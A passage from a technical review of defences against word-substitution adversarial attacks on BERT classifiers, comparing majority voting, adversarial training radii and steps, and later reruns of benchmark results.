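1. It deletes each word to find out which ones matter. The averaged probability drops by 0.06 without "superb" and by 0.03 without "gripping", so the attacker starts with "superb". The vote stays at 100 each time, so all the words look equally unimportant and the order is arbitrary.
2. It tries replacements for "superb". With averaged scores, "sumptuous" lowers the probability to 0.78, and the attacker keeps it. With votes, no replacement changes the count, so the attacker puts "superb" back and moves on.
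3. It tries replacements for "gripping". With averaged scores, "sumptuous" is already in the text, so adding "poignant" brings the probability down to 0.41 and the label flips. With votes, the attacker tests "poignant" next to "superb", sees 100 again and gives up.

The attacker who sees only votes never sends the last text in the table, although both systems would have misclassified it.

The vote is flatter when the copies are more alike. Zeng and colleagues measured this on 1,000 AG News texts at the start of a TextFooler attack, using entropy, which is zero when all the votes go to one label. SAFER's average was 0.006. With 100 copies, a single dissenting vote gives an entropy of about 0.056, so SAFER's average is what would result if one text in ten had a single dissenting vote and the rest were unanimous. RanMASK's average was 0.025 with 5% of the words masked, which is about two words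 in an average news item. With 90% masked, the copies have few visible words in common and often disagree. The average rose to 0.587, about the same as a vote of 73 to 27, and an attacker can see such a vote shift.

### What happened when the votes were replaced

Voting should therefore help SAFER and lightly masked RanMASK much more than heavily masked RanMASK, and it did. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from the benchmark and from Zeng and colleagues' own comparison, both with BERT:

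| Defence | Benchmark, votes | Benchmark, averaged scores | Zeng and colleagues, votes | Zeng and colleagues, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single prediction) | 19.1% | 19.1% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| SAFER | 78.6% | 31.8% | 78.6% | 26.1% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 68.6% | 21.5% | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 47.9% | 37.9% | 51.9% | 47.3% |

In the benchmark, replacing votes with averaged scores cut SAFER's gain from 59.5 points to 12.7. RanMASK's gain with 5% masking fell from 49.5 points to 2.4, which is within sampling error of zero. With 90% masking, its gain fell from 28.8 points to 18.8.

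The benchmark's voting results also include a TextBugger column, but it is unreliable. Its 27.2% for undefended BERT is the BERT-Attack result from the main comparison, while its figure for SAFER is the TextBugger result.

The TextFooler figures have a problem too, because Li and colleagues probably reused some of them from Zeng and colleagues' RanMASK paper. The voting results for SAFER and for RanMASK with 5% masking are identical in the two studies, including the attack success rates of 17.6% and 26.9%. Zeng and colleagues published the two accuracies in June 2021, two months before the benchmark appeared, and Zeng is also an author of the benchmark. SAFER's accuracy of 78.6% under attack and the attack success rate of 17.6% imply a clean accuracy of 78.6 / (1 − 0.176) = 95.4%. That is exactly the figure in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, whereas the benchmark lists 94.3%.

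If so, the fall from 78.6% to 31.8% has more than one cause. In the earlier test, SAFER used TextFooler's own synonym table, which gave an advantage of 14.8 points in the benchmark's test of shared lists. The attack in the later test was also stronger, since it reduced undefended BERT to 5.6%.

Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing both ways of combining the copies against the same attack. When they replaced votes with averaged scores, SAFER's gain fell from 73.0 points to 20.5. RanMASK's fell from 63.0 to 7.6 with 5% masking, and from 46.3 to 41.7 with 90% masking. The size of the effect is a little different, but voting again produced larger gains than averaging.

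Their results for DeepWordBug, an attack that only misspells words, separate the effect of voting from that of the synonym list. A synonym list should help little against typos, yet SAFER kept 78.4% accuracy with voting, almost the same as under TextFooler. When scores were averaged instead, it kept 31.9%, compared with 16.6% for undefended BERT. Most of SAFER's apparent strength against both attacks must therefore have come from voting.

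Majority voting can also mislead a developer who is choosing settings. With voting, RanMASK does better with 5% masking than with 90% (68.6% against 51.9%), but with averaged scores, 90% masking does better (47.3% against 13.2%). The proofs support using 90%, because 5% masking can certify robustness to almost no changed words. Zeng and colleagues warn that relying on votes here could lead to wrong conclusions.

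### Voting in a deployed system

Both groups of researchers still expect voting to help in practice. The operator of a real service can choose what to return with each label, and vote shares need no more computation than averaged scores. An attacker limited to TextFooler or a similar tool will fail more often against a system that votes, whatever the reason.

Voting may not help on every dataset. On IMDB, with RoBERTa as the classifier and 30% masking, Zeng and colleagues found that RanMASK kept 18.0% accuracy under TextFooler with voting and 23.5% with averaged scores. That difference may be due to chance, since the test seems to have used only 200 reviews (all its accuracies are multiples of half a point).

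But the altered text that fools the classifier still exists, and voting only makes it harder for one kind of search to find. Zeng and colleagues expect SAFER's accuracy to drop significantly against an attacker who changes more than one word at a time. In the invented example, such an attacker would have tested "poignant" and "sumptuous" together. Other attacks, called decision-based, need only the final label. Neither study ran one, and Li and colleagues say that researchers lacked effective ways to attack voting systems. An attacker could also run the search on another BERT classifier and send the resulting texts to the service, where some would probably work.

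An operator could hide the same information without any defence by returning only the label from an ordinary BERT classifier. Comparing a voting system with a FreeLB classifier that returns its probabilities therefore partly measures how much information each one reveals. This is why both groups recommend voting for deployment but averaged scores for research meant to show that a defence works.

### The original claims beside the benchmark

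The table shows how many points of accuracy under attack each defence gains over an undefended model. The last two columns give this gain for BERT on AG News under TextFooler, with and without the advantage named in the fourth column.

| Defence | Test in the original paper | Original gain | Advantage | Benchmark gain with it | Benchmark gain without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | BERT on IMDB, 20.1% under TextFooler to 87.4% certified | 67.3 | Shared list | 27.5 | 12.7 |
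| DNE | LSTM on AG News, genetic attack, 9.8% to 89.5% | 79.7 | Shared list | 25.8 | 9.6 |
| ASCC | BERT on IMDB, genetic attack, 16.4% to 70.2% | 53.8 | Shared list | 19.9 | 9.1 |
| SAFER | As above | 67.3 | Votes | 59.5 | 12.7 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | RoBERTa on AG News, TextFooler, 15.8% to 55.1% | 39.3 | Votes | 28.8 | 18.8 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | BERT on AG News, TextFooler, 5.6% to 68.6% | 63.0 | Votes | 49.5 | 2.4 |

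The original tests used different datasets, networks and attacks, so the shared synonym list or majority voting explains only part of the gap between the third column and the last. Zeng and colleagues included the 63.0 points for RanMASK with 5% masking to show how misleading majority voting can be.

SAFER proves a lower bound on its accuracy against any attack that takes its substitutes from SAFER's synonym table. The paper reports that TextFooler reduced undefended BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 91% to 20.1%, and concludes that SAFER's accuracy under the same attack must be at least 87.35%. This bound applies only if TextFooler takes every substitute from SAFER's table, which requires a similarity of at least 0.8 between synonyms. TextFooler normally accepts less similar words. SAFER's accuracy on IMDB was 39.5% against the benchmark's TextFooler, which used a different synonym list. The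 SAFER paper leaves attacks that use words outside the table to future work.

Like Zhou and colleagues with DNE, Dong and colleagues tested ASCC against the genetic attack using that attack's own synonym sets, and they say they did not study how to construct such a list. Their gain for BERT also came with a large drop in clean accuracy on IMDB, from 92.2% to 77.5%. In the benchmark, ASCC scored 87.8% on unaltered reviews, which suggests that Li and colleagues trained their version less aggressively. That may account for some of its weaker results under attack.

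Majority voting affects the RanMASK paper's main comparison even with 90% masking. Zeng and colleagues write that RanMASK beat its competitors on AG News under all three of their attacks, but it did so only with voting, which none of the competitors used. With averaged scores, RanMASK still led under TextFooler, at 42.7% against 24.6% for FreeLB. Under BERT-Attack it scored 30.0%, behind data augmentation at 39.1%, and under DeepWordBug it scored 45.4% against 49.7%.

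FreeLB++ needs no synonym list and classifies each text once, so neither condition inflated its 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News. SAFER beat that only with majority voting. When it averaged scores instead and used the attacker's own synonym list, it reached 46.6%, which is 4.9 points lower and slightly more than the sampling margin.

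## Varying the perturbation radius: what FreeLB++ showed

FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the projection and with more ascent steps per training update (30 on AG News, instead of two or three). Li and colleagues attribute its high accuracy under attack to larger shifts during training. They support this with a short inequality and two experiments, one on the radius and one on the number of steps.

### Why the number of steps limits the shift

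Each ascent step uses only the gradient's direction, so it adds a vector of length exactly α, the step size. The sum of two vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. Without projection, therefore:

‖δₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖δₜ‖ + α

After t steps from a starting shift δ₀, this gives:

‖δₜ‖ ≤ ‖δ₀‖ + tα

The starting shift is usually tiny, so Li and colleagues leave it out and write the limit as tα. If ε is larger than this limit, the projection has no effect, and the number of steps limits how far the search can go.

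Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained FreeLB and two other methods with settings that illustrate this. They used a starting shift of 0.02, a step size of 0.01, 10 steps and a radius of 1. The table shows the longest possible shift with their radius and with a much smaller one:

| Steps | Longest possible shift, ε = 1 | Longest possible shift, ε = 0.05 |
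|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 98 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

With 10 steps, no shift can exceed 0.12, so a radius of 1 has no effect and would produce the same model as a radius of 100. With a radius of 0.05, the projection can start to act after the third step. The remaining steps can then change the shift's direction but not lengthen it beyond 0.05.

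A shift reaches the full length tα only if all t steps point the same way. If every step were at right angles to all the others, 30 steps would produce a length of only √30 × α, or about 5.5α. The true length is probably much closer to 30α. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) compared one-step and multi-step shifts on 1,000 IMDB reviews. More than 90% of the components had the same sign in both shifts, so the later steps mostly continued in the direction of the first.

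Li and colleagues give no value for α, so the size of FreeLB++'s shifts is unknown. For their main results, they report a "step size" of 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB, but they must mean the number of steps. Their experiment finds the best result at t = 30, and a single step of length 30 would be 50 times the largest radius in the FreeLB paper.

Later researchers had to choose a step size themselves. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) describes FreeLB++ as FreeLB with 10 steps and a maximum norm of 1. With 10 steps, that maximum limits the perturbation only if the step size α is above about 0.1, ten times the value Zhu and Rao used. Two studies that both report a radius of 1 can therefore train on perturbations of very different lengths.

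### The radius experiment on AG News

Li and colleagues trained PGD-K and FreeLB with three radii and without projection, then attacked each model:

| Method | Radius ε | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-K | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD-K | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD-K | 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| PGD-K | No projection | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
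| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| FreeLB | No projection | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

The results for a radius of 1 and for no projection are identical, as the bound implies if no shift grew longer than 1. The results for a radius of 0.1 differ, so some shifts grew longer than 0.1. The longest shifts without projection were therefore between 0.1 and 1, provided that Li and colleagues ran both the radius-1 and no-projection settings and did not copy one row from the other.

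Under TextFooler, the radius made a large difference to both methods. PGD-K's accuracy doubled as the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.1, then hardly changed. FreeLB improved more gradually, gaining 5.6 points and then 9.7.

One of the PGD-K figures must be wrong. At a radius of 1, Li and colleagues report an accuracy under TextFooler of 45.2% and an attack success rate of 55.3%, which together imply an impossible clean accuracy:

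45.2% / (1 − 0.553) = 101.1%

If the success rate is correct, accuracy under attack was about 42.6%, slightly below the result at a radius of 0.1. Either way, PGD-K had made nearly all of its gain by that radius.

In the benchmark, PGD-K came last of the eleven defences on AG News under TextFooler, with 24.8%. At a radius of 0.1 it would have come second, five points ahead of data augmentation, so it ranked last because of its radius, not the method itself. Li and colleagues did not run the same experiment for TA-VAT, which might have gained as much.

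Plain FreeLB was probably held back in the same way. Its scores in the main comparison, 31.6% under TextFooler and 43.9% under BERT-Attack, are close to the table's scores for a radius of 0.01. FreeLB++'s lead over FreeLB would probably have been smaller if the benchmark had used the larger radii that the FreeLB paper lists for most tasks.

FreeLB's result at a radius of 0.01 is odd. A shift of that length, spread evenly over a 44-word news item, moves each embedding by about 0.0015, yet the FreeLB model scored 11.4 points above the undefended one under TextFooler and 16.4 points above it under BERT-Attack. PGD-K gained only 2.7 and 4.3 points at the same radius. Some of FreeLB's gain may therefore come from another part of its procedure, such as collecting gradients over several passes, or from chance differences between training runs.

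Enlarging the radius did not help FreeLB under BERT-Attack. Its accuracy went from 43.6% to 40.0% and then 42.5%, and FreeLB++ with 30 steps scored 41.8%. These differences are all within the sampling margin of about 4.3 points. PGD-K improved under BERT-Attack, but only to FreeLB's starting level. Training on small shifts may do little against BERT-Attack's substitutes, which often change the meaning, but nobody has tested that explanation.

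Li and colleagues write that clean accuracy also rises with the radius, but the results show only that it did not fall much. FreeLB was 0.6 points less accurate at a radius of 1 than at 0.1, and all eight results lie within 0.6 points of each other, about the sampling margin for 7,600 test items.

Larger perturbations did lower clean accuracy on the film-review sentences of SST-2. *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* varied the step size for PGD and FreeLB on BERT-base from 0.01 to 0.07. Accuracy under attack rose with the step size while clean accuracy fell, and training stopped converging when the steps became too large. In the paper's main test, PGD with a step size of 0.04 had a clean accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 92.3% for undefended BERT.

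Text length probably explains part of the difference from AG News. An SST-2 sentence has 17 words on average, so a perturbation of the same total size moves each word about 1.6 times as far as in a news item.

### Adding steps

After removing the projection, Li and colleagues varied the number of steps for FreeLB++ and for PGD-K++, their name for PGD-K without projection. Both methods had their highest clean accuracy at 5 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD-K++, then fell with more steps.

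The two experiments roughly separate FreeLB++'s gain under TextFooler into the effects of a larger radius and of more steps. FreeLB scored 30.5% with a radius of 0.01 and 45.8% without projection, a gain of 15.3 points. Using 30 steps raised the score to 51.5%, a further 5.7 points, slightly more than the sampling margin. PGD-K gained 23.4 points from the larger radius alone, or about 21 if its success rate is the correct figure. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing larger perturbations, and FreeLB's way of collecting gradients was not necessary for it.

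Without projection, each extra step also increases the maximum perturbation radius. *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* separates the number of steps from the radius by keeping the product of steps and step size at 0.4. With PGD on BERT-base, the settings ranged from 2 steps of 0.2 to 7 steps of 0.057. Accuracy under attack was highest with 5 or 6 steps. Smaller steps follow the changing gradient more closely, which seems to help up to a point, but the paper concludes that a very large number of steps is unnecessary.

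The same paper offers a reason why FreeLB++ needs more steps than PGD-K++. It approximates the rise in loss at each step by multiplying the step by the gradient. If the step δᵢ is α times the gradient, that rise is ‖δᵢ‖²/α, and the loss after k steps is approximately:

L(x + δ₁ + … + δₖ) ≈ L(x) + (1/α) · Σ ‖δᵢ‖²

The first term is the loss on the unaltered text, and the sum is the extra loss from the shifts. PGD trains on the final shift only, so all k parts of the sum count in full. FreeLB averages the loss over all its steps, and each step affects only the shifts from that step onward, so the parts have a combined weight of (k + 1)/2. With 10 steps, the weight is 10 for PGD and 5.5 for FreeLB, so FreeLB would need 19 steps to match PGD. Li and colleagues found that 10 steps worked best for PGD and 30 for FreeLB, which is a larger difference in the same direction.

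Li and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the rise and fall. Training with few steps explores too little of the space around each text to prepare the classifier for a strong attack, while too many steps make the shifted texts so unlike the originals that training on them harms the model.

The extra steps also make training slow. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that FreeLB++ took almost 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning over seven passes through a set of short film reviews.

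### Do larger shifts cover real synonyms?

One natural explanation for these results is that a small radius excludes the synonyms an attacker uses and a larger one includes them. Wang and colleagues build this idea into their definition of an adversarial text, in which every word's embedding must lie within ε of the embedding it replaces. They justify it by noting that most attackers limit how far a substitute may be from the original word. But TextFooler measures that distance in its own table of word vectors, and two words that are close there may be far apart in BERT's embedding space.

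The explanation makes a prediction that distances could test. Suppose an attacker replaces m words, and each new embedding lies at a distance d from the old one. The length of the whole shift is then:

√(m · d²) = d√m

In the benchmark, an attacker can change up to 13 words of an average news item, which gives a shift of 3.6d. A radius of 1 covers this attack only if d is below 0.28, and a radius of 0.1 only if d is below 0.028.

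Two recent papers measured distances of this kind, but for other models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, used BERT-tiny, a much smaller version of BERT. They report that changing every number in the embeddings by 0.001 to 0.002 covers 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, which puts that distance at about 0.03. They measure distance as the largest change in any single number. Euclidean distance is never smaller than this, so it is also at least about 0.03.

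Thirteen swaps of that size would add up to at least 0.11. If BERT-base's embeddings were spaced like BERT-tiny's, a radius of 0.1 would not cover a full attack, even one that used only the nearest tokens, which need not be synonyms. Yet this radius gave PGD-K nearly all of its gain. The calculation is not conclusive, because BERT-base may be spaced differently and many attacks succeed with fewer swaps, and a single swap of length 0.03 would fit within the radius.

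*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares the distances between synonyms, antonyms, random pairs of words, and words and their misspellings. Using the same measure as Zhang, Huang and colleagues, it finds that a limit of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonym pairs. This limit is about a thirtieth of the nearest-token distance in BERT-tiny, so distances from one model are a poor guide to another. The paper describes its comparison as only a heuristic, partly because a substitution moves one word while a radius allows every word to move at once. Neither paper measures the ordinary distance between synonyms in BERT-base, which is needed to test the explanation.

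Formento and colleagues think real substitutions often fall outside the perturbation radius, because most attackers choose words without seeing the embeddings. They found that attacked texts form separate clusters from the originals in BERT's output, but they did not measure whether the substitutions fall outside the radius in the embedding table.

Formento and colleagues also show what many ascent steps did to one text. They shifted the embeddings of a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods, then replaced each one with the nearest real token. "Already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". The new words are not synonyms, so if FreeLB++ moves embeddings as far as other tokens, those tokens may be unrelated to the original words. However, the paper lists a step size of 5 and about 30 steps for this example, which allows a shift of up to 150, while no shift in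 the radius experiment by Li and colleagues appears to have been longer than 1. If the printed step size is correct, the example shows the effect of extreme shifts, not of normal FreeLB++ training.

ASCC trains on the region between a word's listed synonyms, so it should have an advantage over methods that use a ball of fixed radius if covering synonyms were the main benefit. Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, compared ASCC with their own ball-based method on IMDB, using RoBERTa. ASCC kept 51.9% accuracy under TextFooler and 48.1% under BERT-Attack, while their method kept 74.4% and 55.1%.

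This comparison has two weaknesses. ASCC used the synonym list from its original paper, which differs from the attackers' lists, so it covered partly the wrong region. It may also have needed more training. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 2.3% after about five hours, 18.3% after seven and 51.9% after ten, and was still rising quickly when the test ended.

Another possible explanation applies even if no synonym lies inside the radius. A single normalised step of length α raises the loss by approximately α times the length of the gradient. Training on the shifted embeddings therefore penalises long gradients, which makes the loss change more slowly as an embedding moves from its original position. Even a synonym outside the radius would then raise the loss less than before. This would account for the large gain at a radius of 0.1, but none of these papers tests the two explanations against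 each other.

### One large step instead of many small ones

If the later steps mostly repeat the direction of the first, a single longer step should work about as well. Yang, Liu and He built their method, Fast Adversarial Training, on this idea. For each training text, the procedure does the following:

1. It gives the starting shift the same signs as the shift for this text in the previous epoch (one pass through the training data). The sizes are random and small.
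2. It calculates the gradient once and takes a single step of length ε = 0.2.
3. It updates the classifier on the shifted text.

The starting shift is based on another observation, that 77% to 97% of the numbers in a text's shift kept their sign from one epoch to the next.

The method needs two backward passes per text in each epoch, one for the shift and one for the update. PGD with five steps needs six. Ten epochs of PGD therefore involve the same computation as 30 epochs of Fast Adversarial Training, 60 passes per text. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler for BERT-base:

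| Dataset | Undefended | PGD, 5 steps, 10 epochs | Fast, 10 epochs | Fast, 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5% | 26.3% | 37.8% | 70.8% |
| AG News | 20.5% | 37.2% | 37.1% | 62.3% |
| QNLI | 5.3% | 28.1% | 29.1% | 48.3% |

After 30 epochs, clean accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of undefended BERT. With equal computation, the single-step method was 20 to 45 points ahead of PGD. After 10 epochs, it was ahead on IMDB but about level on the other two datasets, so most of its advantage came from the extra epochs.

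Yang and colleagues also trained PGD for 30 epochs on IMDB, which took three times as long as their single-step method. PGD then slightly outperformed a version of their method with random starting shifts, but was slightly behind the full version. Multi-step search is therefore not inherently worse, but it allows fewer epochs in the same training time.

The undefended and PGD results in the table come from an earlier paper by Liu and colleagues, so each row combines results from different experiments. Yang and colleagues ran these baselines themselves on a fourth dataset, DBpedia, where PGD scored 66.5% and their method 92.0%. They did the same with RoBERTa on IMDB, where PGD scored 49.4%, TA-VAT 66.8% and their method 74.4%. Their method led the next-best one by 7.6 points there, compared with 30.3 points for BERT on the same dataset with copied baselines.

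The defended model kept 46.8% accuracy on IMDB against GBDA, an attack that searches with the model's own gradients, while undefended BERT kept 0.4%. The defence therefore does not work only by giving black-box attackers unhelpful probabilities.

The shifts are stable enough to reuse. In one variant, Yang and colleagues recalculated each shift only every third epoch, which cut the computation by a third. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 70.8% to 64.0% on IMDB and from 62.3% to 60.1% on AG News.

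These experiments also test the radius more directly than Li and colleagues' experiment did, because a single step moves the embeddings by almost exactly ε. Yang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1. Accuracy under TextFooler was highest at 0.2, changed little between 0.1 and 0.4, and fell clearly at larger values, as did clean accuracy. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' good results with a radius of 1, since their shifts may have been much shorter.

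The best radius was 0.2 on IMDB, AG News and QNLI, although by the paper's count the average text has 268 words on IMDB and 40 on AG News. A total shift of 0.2 moves each word of the average AG News text about 2.6 times as far as each word of the average IMDB text. If the aim were to reach synonyms, longer texts should need a larger radius. This evidence is weak, however, because a wide range of values worked almost equally well.

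### Robust overfitting

More training epochs do not always help. Zhu and Rao trained BERT-base on SST-2 for 100 epochs with 10-step FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT. During training they measured the loss on shifted embeddings, running a fresh 10-step search for each text. This loss fell almost to zero on the training texts within a few epochs, but rose on the test texts as training continued. They call this robust overfitting, in which the model memorises the shifted versions of its training texts and does not learn to handle shifts of new ones.

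They then attacked the training texts with longer searches. The FreeLB and TA-VAT models classified nearly all of them correctly up to about 10 steps, the number used in training, but did much worse beyond that. At the step size used, 10 steps allow a shift of 0.12 and 30 steps allow 0.32, so the protection weakened soon after the shifts exceeded the size seen in training. This is evidence against the idea that a flatter loss protects the model far outside the radius. But the search follows the worst direction it can find, and a synonym will rarely lie in exactly that direction.

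Stronger dropout and weight decay, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not solve the problem. Flooding worked better. It replaces the training loss J₀ with:

J = |J₀ − b| + b

Here b is a small chosen value. If b is 0.1 and the loss J₀ falls to 0.04, J becomes 0.16, and the next update pushes J₀ back up towards 0.1. The model never reaches zero loss, so it cannot memorise every shifted text. With flooding, the loss on shifted test texts stayed low instead of rising.

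The benefit did not carry over reliably to word substitutions. These are the accuracies under TextFooler on SST-2, where undefended BERT scored 7.0%:

| Method | Without flooding | With flooding |
|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| TA-VAT | 14.6% | 11.2% |
| InfoBERT | 6.3% | 6.8% |

FreeLB gained 3.0 points and TA-VAT lost 3.3. With only 872 texts, both changes are about as large as the sampling margin. Zhu and Rao conclude that a model can resist gradient-based shifts without resisting word substitutions to the same degree.

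Yang and colleagues saw much less overfitting. When they trained for 10, 20, 30 and 40 epochs, accuracy under TextFooler rose quickly at first and levelled off after 30 epochs on AG News and QNLI. It fell slightly after 30 on IMDB, which they attribute to the shifts becoming too similar from one epoch to the next. The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement, because a model's loss can rise while its accuracy stays the same if it becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

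Short training may also have limited the methods in the 2021 benchmark. According to Yang and colleagues, Li and colleagues trained PGD for only ten epochs to save time, and after ten epochs the single-step method had reached barely half of its final accuracy on IMDB.

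## Reruns by later studies, 2021 to 2026

Li and colleagues reported a single result for each defence, so other researchers' runs are the main check on their ranking. Since 2021 several groups have tested some of the same defences on BERT, mostly as baselines for their own new methods. On AG News under TextFooler, the older defences raised accuracy by roughly as much as in Li and colleagues' benchmark, although the accuracies themselves were often ten or more points higher. FreeLB++ usually helped, but no later group reproduced its full gain.

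### Two studies with the 2021 limits

Nguyen and Luu kept to the benchmark's limits and attacked 1,000 random test texts from each dataset, comparing their own defence, TMD, with ASCC, DNE and SAFER. A year later, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the same limits and sample size in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* to compare their defence, AdvFooler, with ASCC, SAFER, RanMASK, InfoBERT, FreeLB and TMD. Neither comparison included FreeLB++, which had won the benchmark.

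The table gives the accuracy of undefended BERT under TextFooler, followed by the points that each defence added to it.

| | AG News, Li and colleagues | AG News, Nguyen and Luu | AG News, Hoang and colleagues | IMDB, Li and colleagues | IMDB, Nguyen and Luu | IMDB, Hoang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended accuracy | 19.1% | 27.9% | 36.8% | 10.3% | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| Gain, RanMASK | 18.8 | – | 17.8 | 11.7 | – | 23.9 |
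| Gain, SAFER | 12.7 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 29.2 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| Gain, InfoBERT | 12.7 | – | 10.7 | 8.9 | – | 13.4 |
| Gain, FreeLB | 12.5 | – | 13.1 | 19.1 | – | 17.0 |
| Gain, DNE | 9.6 | 5.7 | – | 17.7 | 20.7 | – |
| Gain, ASCC | 9.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| Gain, TMD | – | 22.1 | 14.8 | – | 41.9 | 33.2 |
| Gain, AdvFooler | – | – | 13.3 | – | – | 37.2 |

Gains over the undefended model are a better comparison between studies than raw scores. On AG News, FreeLB scored 31.6% in the benchmark and 49.9% in Hoang and colleagues' rerun, but their undefended model also scored almost 18 points higher, so FreeLB's gain hardly changed. On IMDB, where the undefended scores were close, FreeLB scored 29.4% in the benchmark and 28.9% in the rerun.

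A difference between two gains depends on four measured accuracies, so its sampling margin is about 5.5 points. On AG News, the differences between the repeated gains and the benchmark's are all at or within that margin. On IMDB, SAFER gained 8 to 9 points more than in the benchmark, and RanMASK's gain doubled.

RanMASK's higher result is probably more reliable, because its benchmark figures for IMDB are inconsistent. Hoang and colleagues' figures imply a clean accuracy of 92.1%, close to the 92.6% they report. They also seem to have averaged the scores of RanMASK's copies, since its gain of 17.8 points on AG News is much closer to the 18.8 points it gained with averaging in the benchmark than to the 28.8 it gained with votes.

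Later studies ranked the defences in much the same order as the benchmark. In the benchmark and in Nguyen and Luu's tests, SAFER ranked above DNE, and DNE above ASCC, on both datasets, although the three are too close together on AG News for their order to mean much. On Yelp reviews, which Li and colleagues did not use, DNE beat SAFER by 31.2% to 25.8%. In Hoang and colleagues' tests, as in the benchmark, RanMASK led the older defences on AG News and SAFER led them on IMDB.

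The studies agree less under other attacks. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB gained 16.7 points in the benchmark but 5.5 in Hoang and colleagues' study. ASCC gained 5.5 points in the benchmark but scored 6.9 points below the undefended model in Nguyen and Luu's study and 0.6 below it in Hoang and colleagues'. In Nguyen and Luu's PWWS tests on AG News, SAFER did no better than undefended BERT, and DNE and ASCC scored 5.2 and 6.4 points below it.

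### Why undefended BERT scored so differently

Hoang and colleagues' undefended model kept 36.8% accuracy on AG News, a higher score than seven of the eleven defended models had in the 2021 benchmark. Random sampling of the test texts explains only about 4 points of such a gap.

Differences between training runs explain little of the gap between laboratories' results. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* is one of the few studies with repeated runs. Undefended BERT's accuracy under attack on AG News averaged 37.5% over three random seeds, with a spread of 0.7 points on a fixed set of 1,000 texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the spread reached 4.4 points, still far less than the gap between laboratories.

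Hoang and colleagues seem to have attacked some of the same trained models as Nguyen and Luu. Both studies report clean accuracy on IMDB of 88.48% for BERT with ASCC and 92.62% for RoBERTa with ASCC, and the clean accuracy of their undefended BERT models differs by only 0.01 points on 25,000 reviews. If these are the same models, only a difference in the attack or in the sample of reviews can explain why undefended BERT kept 2.3% accuracy under attack in one study and 11.9% in the other.

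The limit on sentence similarity may explain the gaps between the studies. Nguyen and Luu describe the limit of 0.84 as a cosine, which allows an angle of 33 degrees between the two sentence vectors, while TextAttack's version allows 29. Formento and colleagues varied this angle on MR, a set of short film reviews. Undefended BERT kept 14.0% accuracy with a limit of 30 degrees and 13.6% with 60, so a slightly looser limit should hardly matter. With a limit of 15 degrees it kept 40.4%. Making the limit slightly too strict by mistake could therefore produce gaps as large as those between the studies, but nobody has traced the cause.

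### How TMD and AdvFooler work

Nguyen and Luu's Textual Manifold-based Defense (TMD) is based on the assumption that BERT's vectors for ordinary texts fill only a small region of the space, and that attacked texts fall outside it. In their test on IMDB, reviews altered by BERT-Attack lay clearly farther from the region than the originals did, but reviews with the same share of words replaced by random synonyms did not.

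TMD moves each incoming text back into the region before classifying it:

1. Before deployment, the developer trains a generator G, a network that turns a cluster number c and random numbers z into vectors like those BERT produces for ordinary texts.
2. For an incoming text with vector t, a second network picks the most likely cluster c.
3. The system draws several random values of z, keeps the one whose output is closest to t, and classifies that output instead of t:

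t̂ = G(z\*, c), where z\* is the drawn value that makes ‖G(z, c) − t‖ smallest

The number of clusters matters because BERT's vectors form separate groups, while an ordinary generator can only produce one connected region. When Nguyen and Luu used an ordinary generator, accuracy on IMDB under BERT-Attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3%.

Hoang and colleagues reran TMD under TextFooler and measured accuracies of 51.6% on AG News and 45.1% on IMDB, close to the original 50.0% and 44.2%. FreeLB++ scored 51.5% and 45.3% in the benchmark, but none of these studies tested both methods, and the methods' scores can't be compared across papers because the undefended models scored differently. Nguyen and Luu's claim that TMD consistently beat earlier defences is slightly too strong. On BERT, SAFER did better than TMD under PWWS on IMDB, and DNE did better under BERT-Attack on Yelp, with 43.8% against TMD's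 28.6%.

The random draws may also help TMD for a reason unrelated to the region. They can give the same text slightly different probabilities each time, which makes it harder for a greedy attacker to tell which swap worked.

AdvFooler uses this effect deliberately. It adds a little random noise to BERT's internal vectors at every layer while classifying, and needs no training. The attacker's importance score for a word becomes:

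noisy importance = true importance + v

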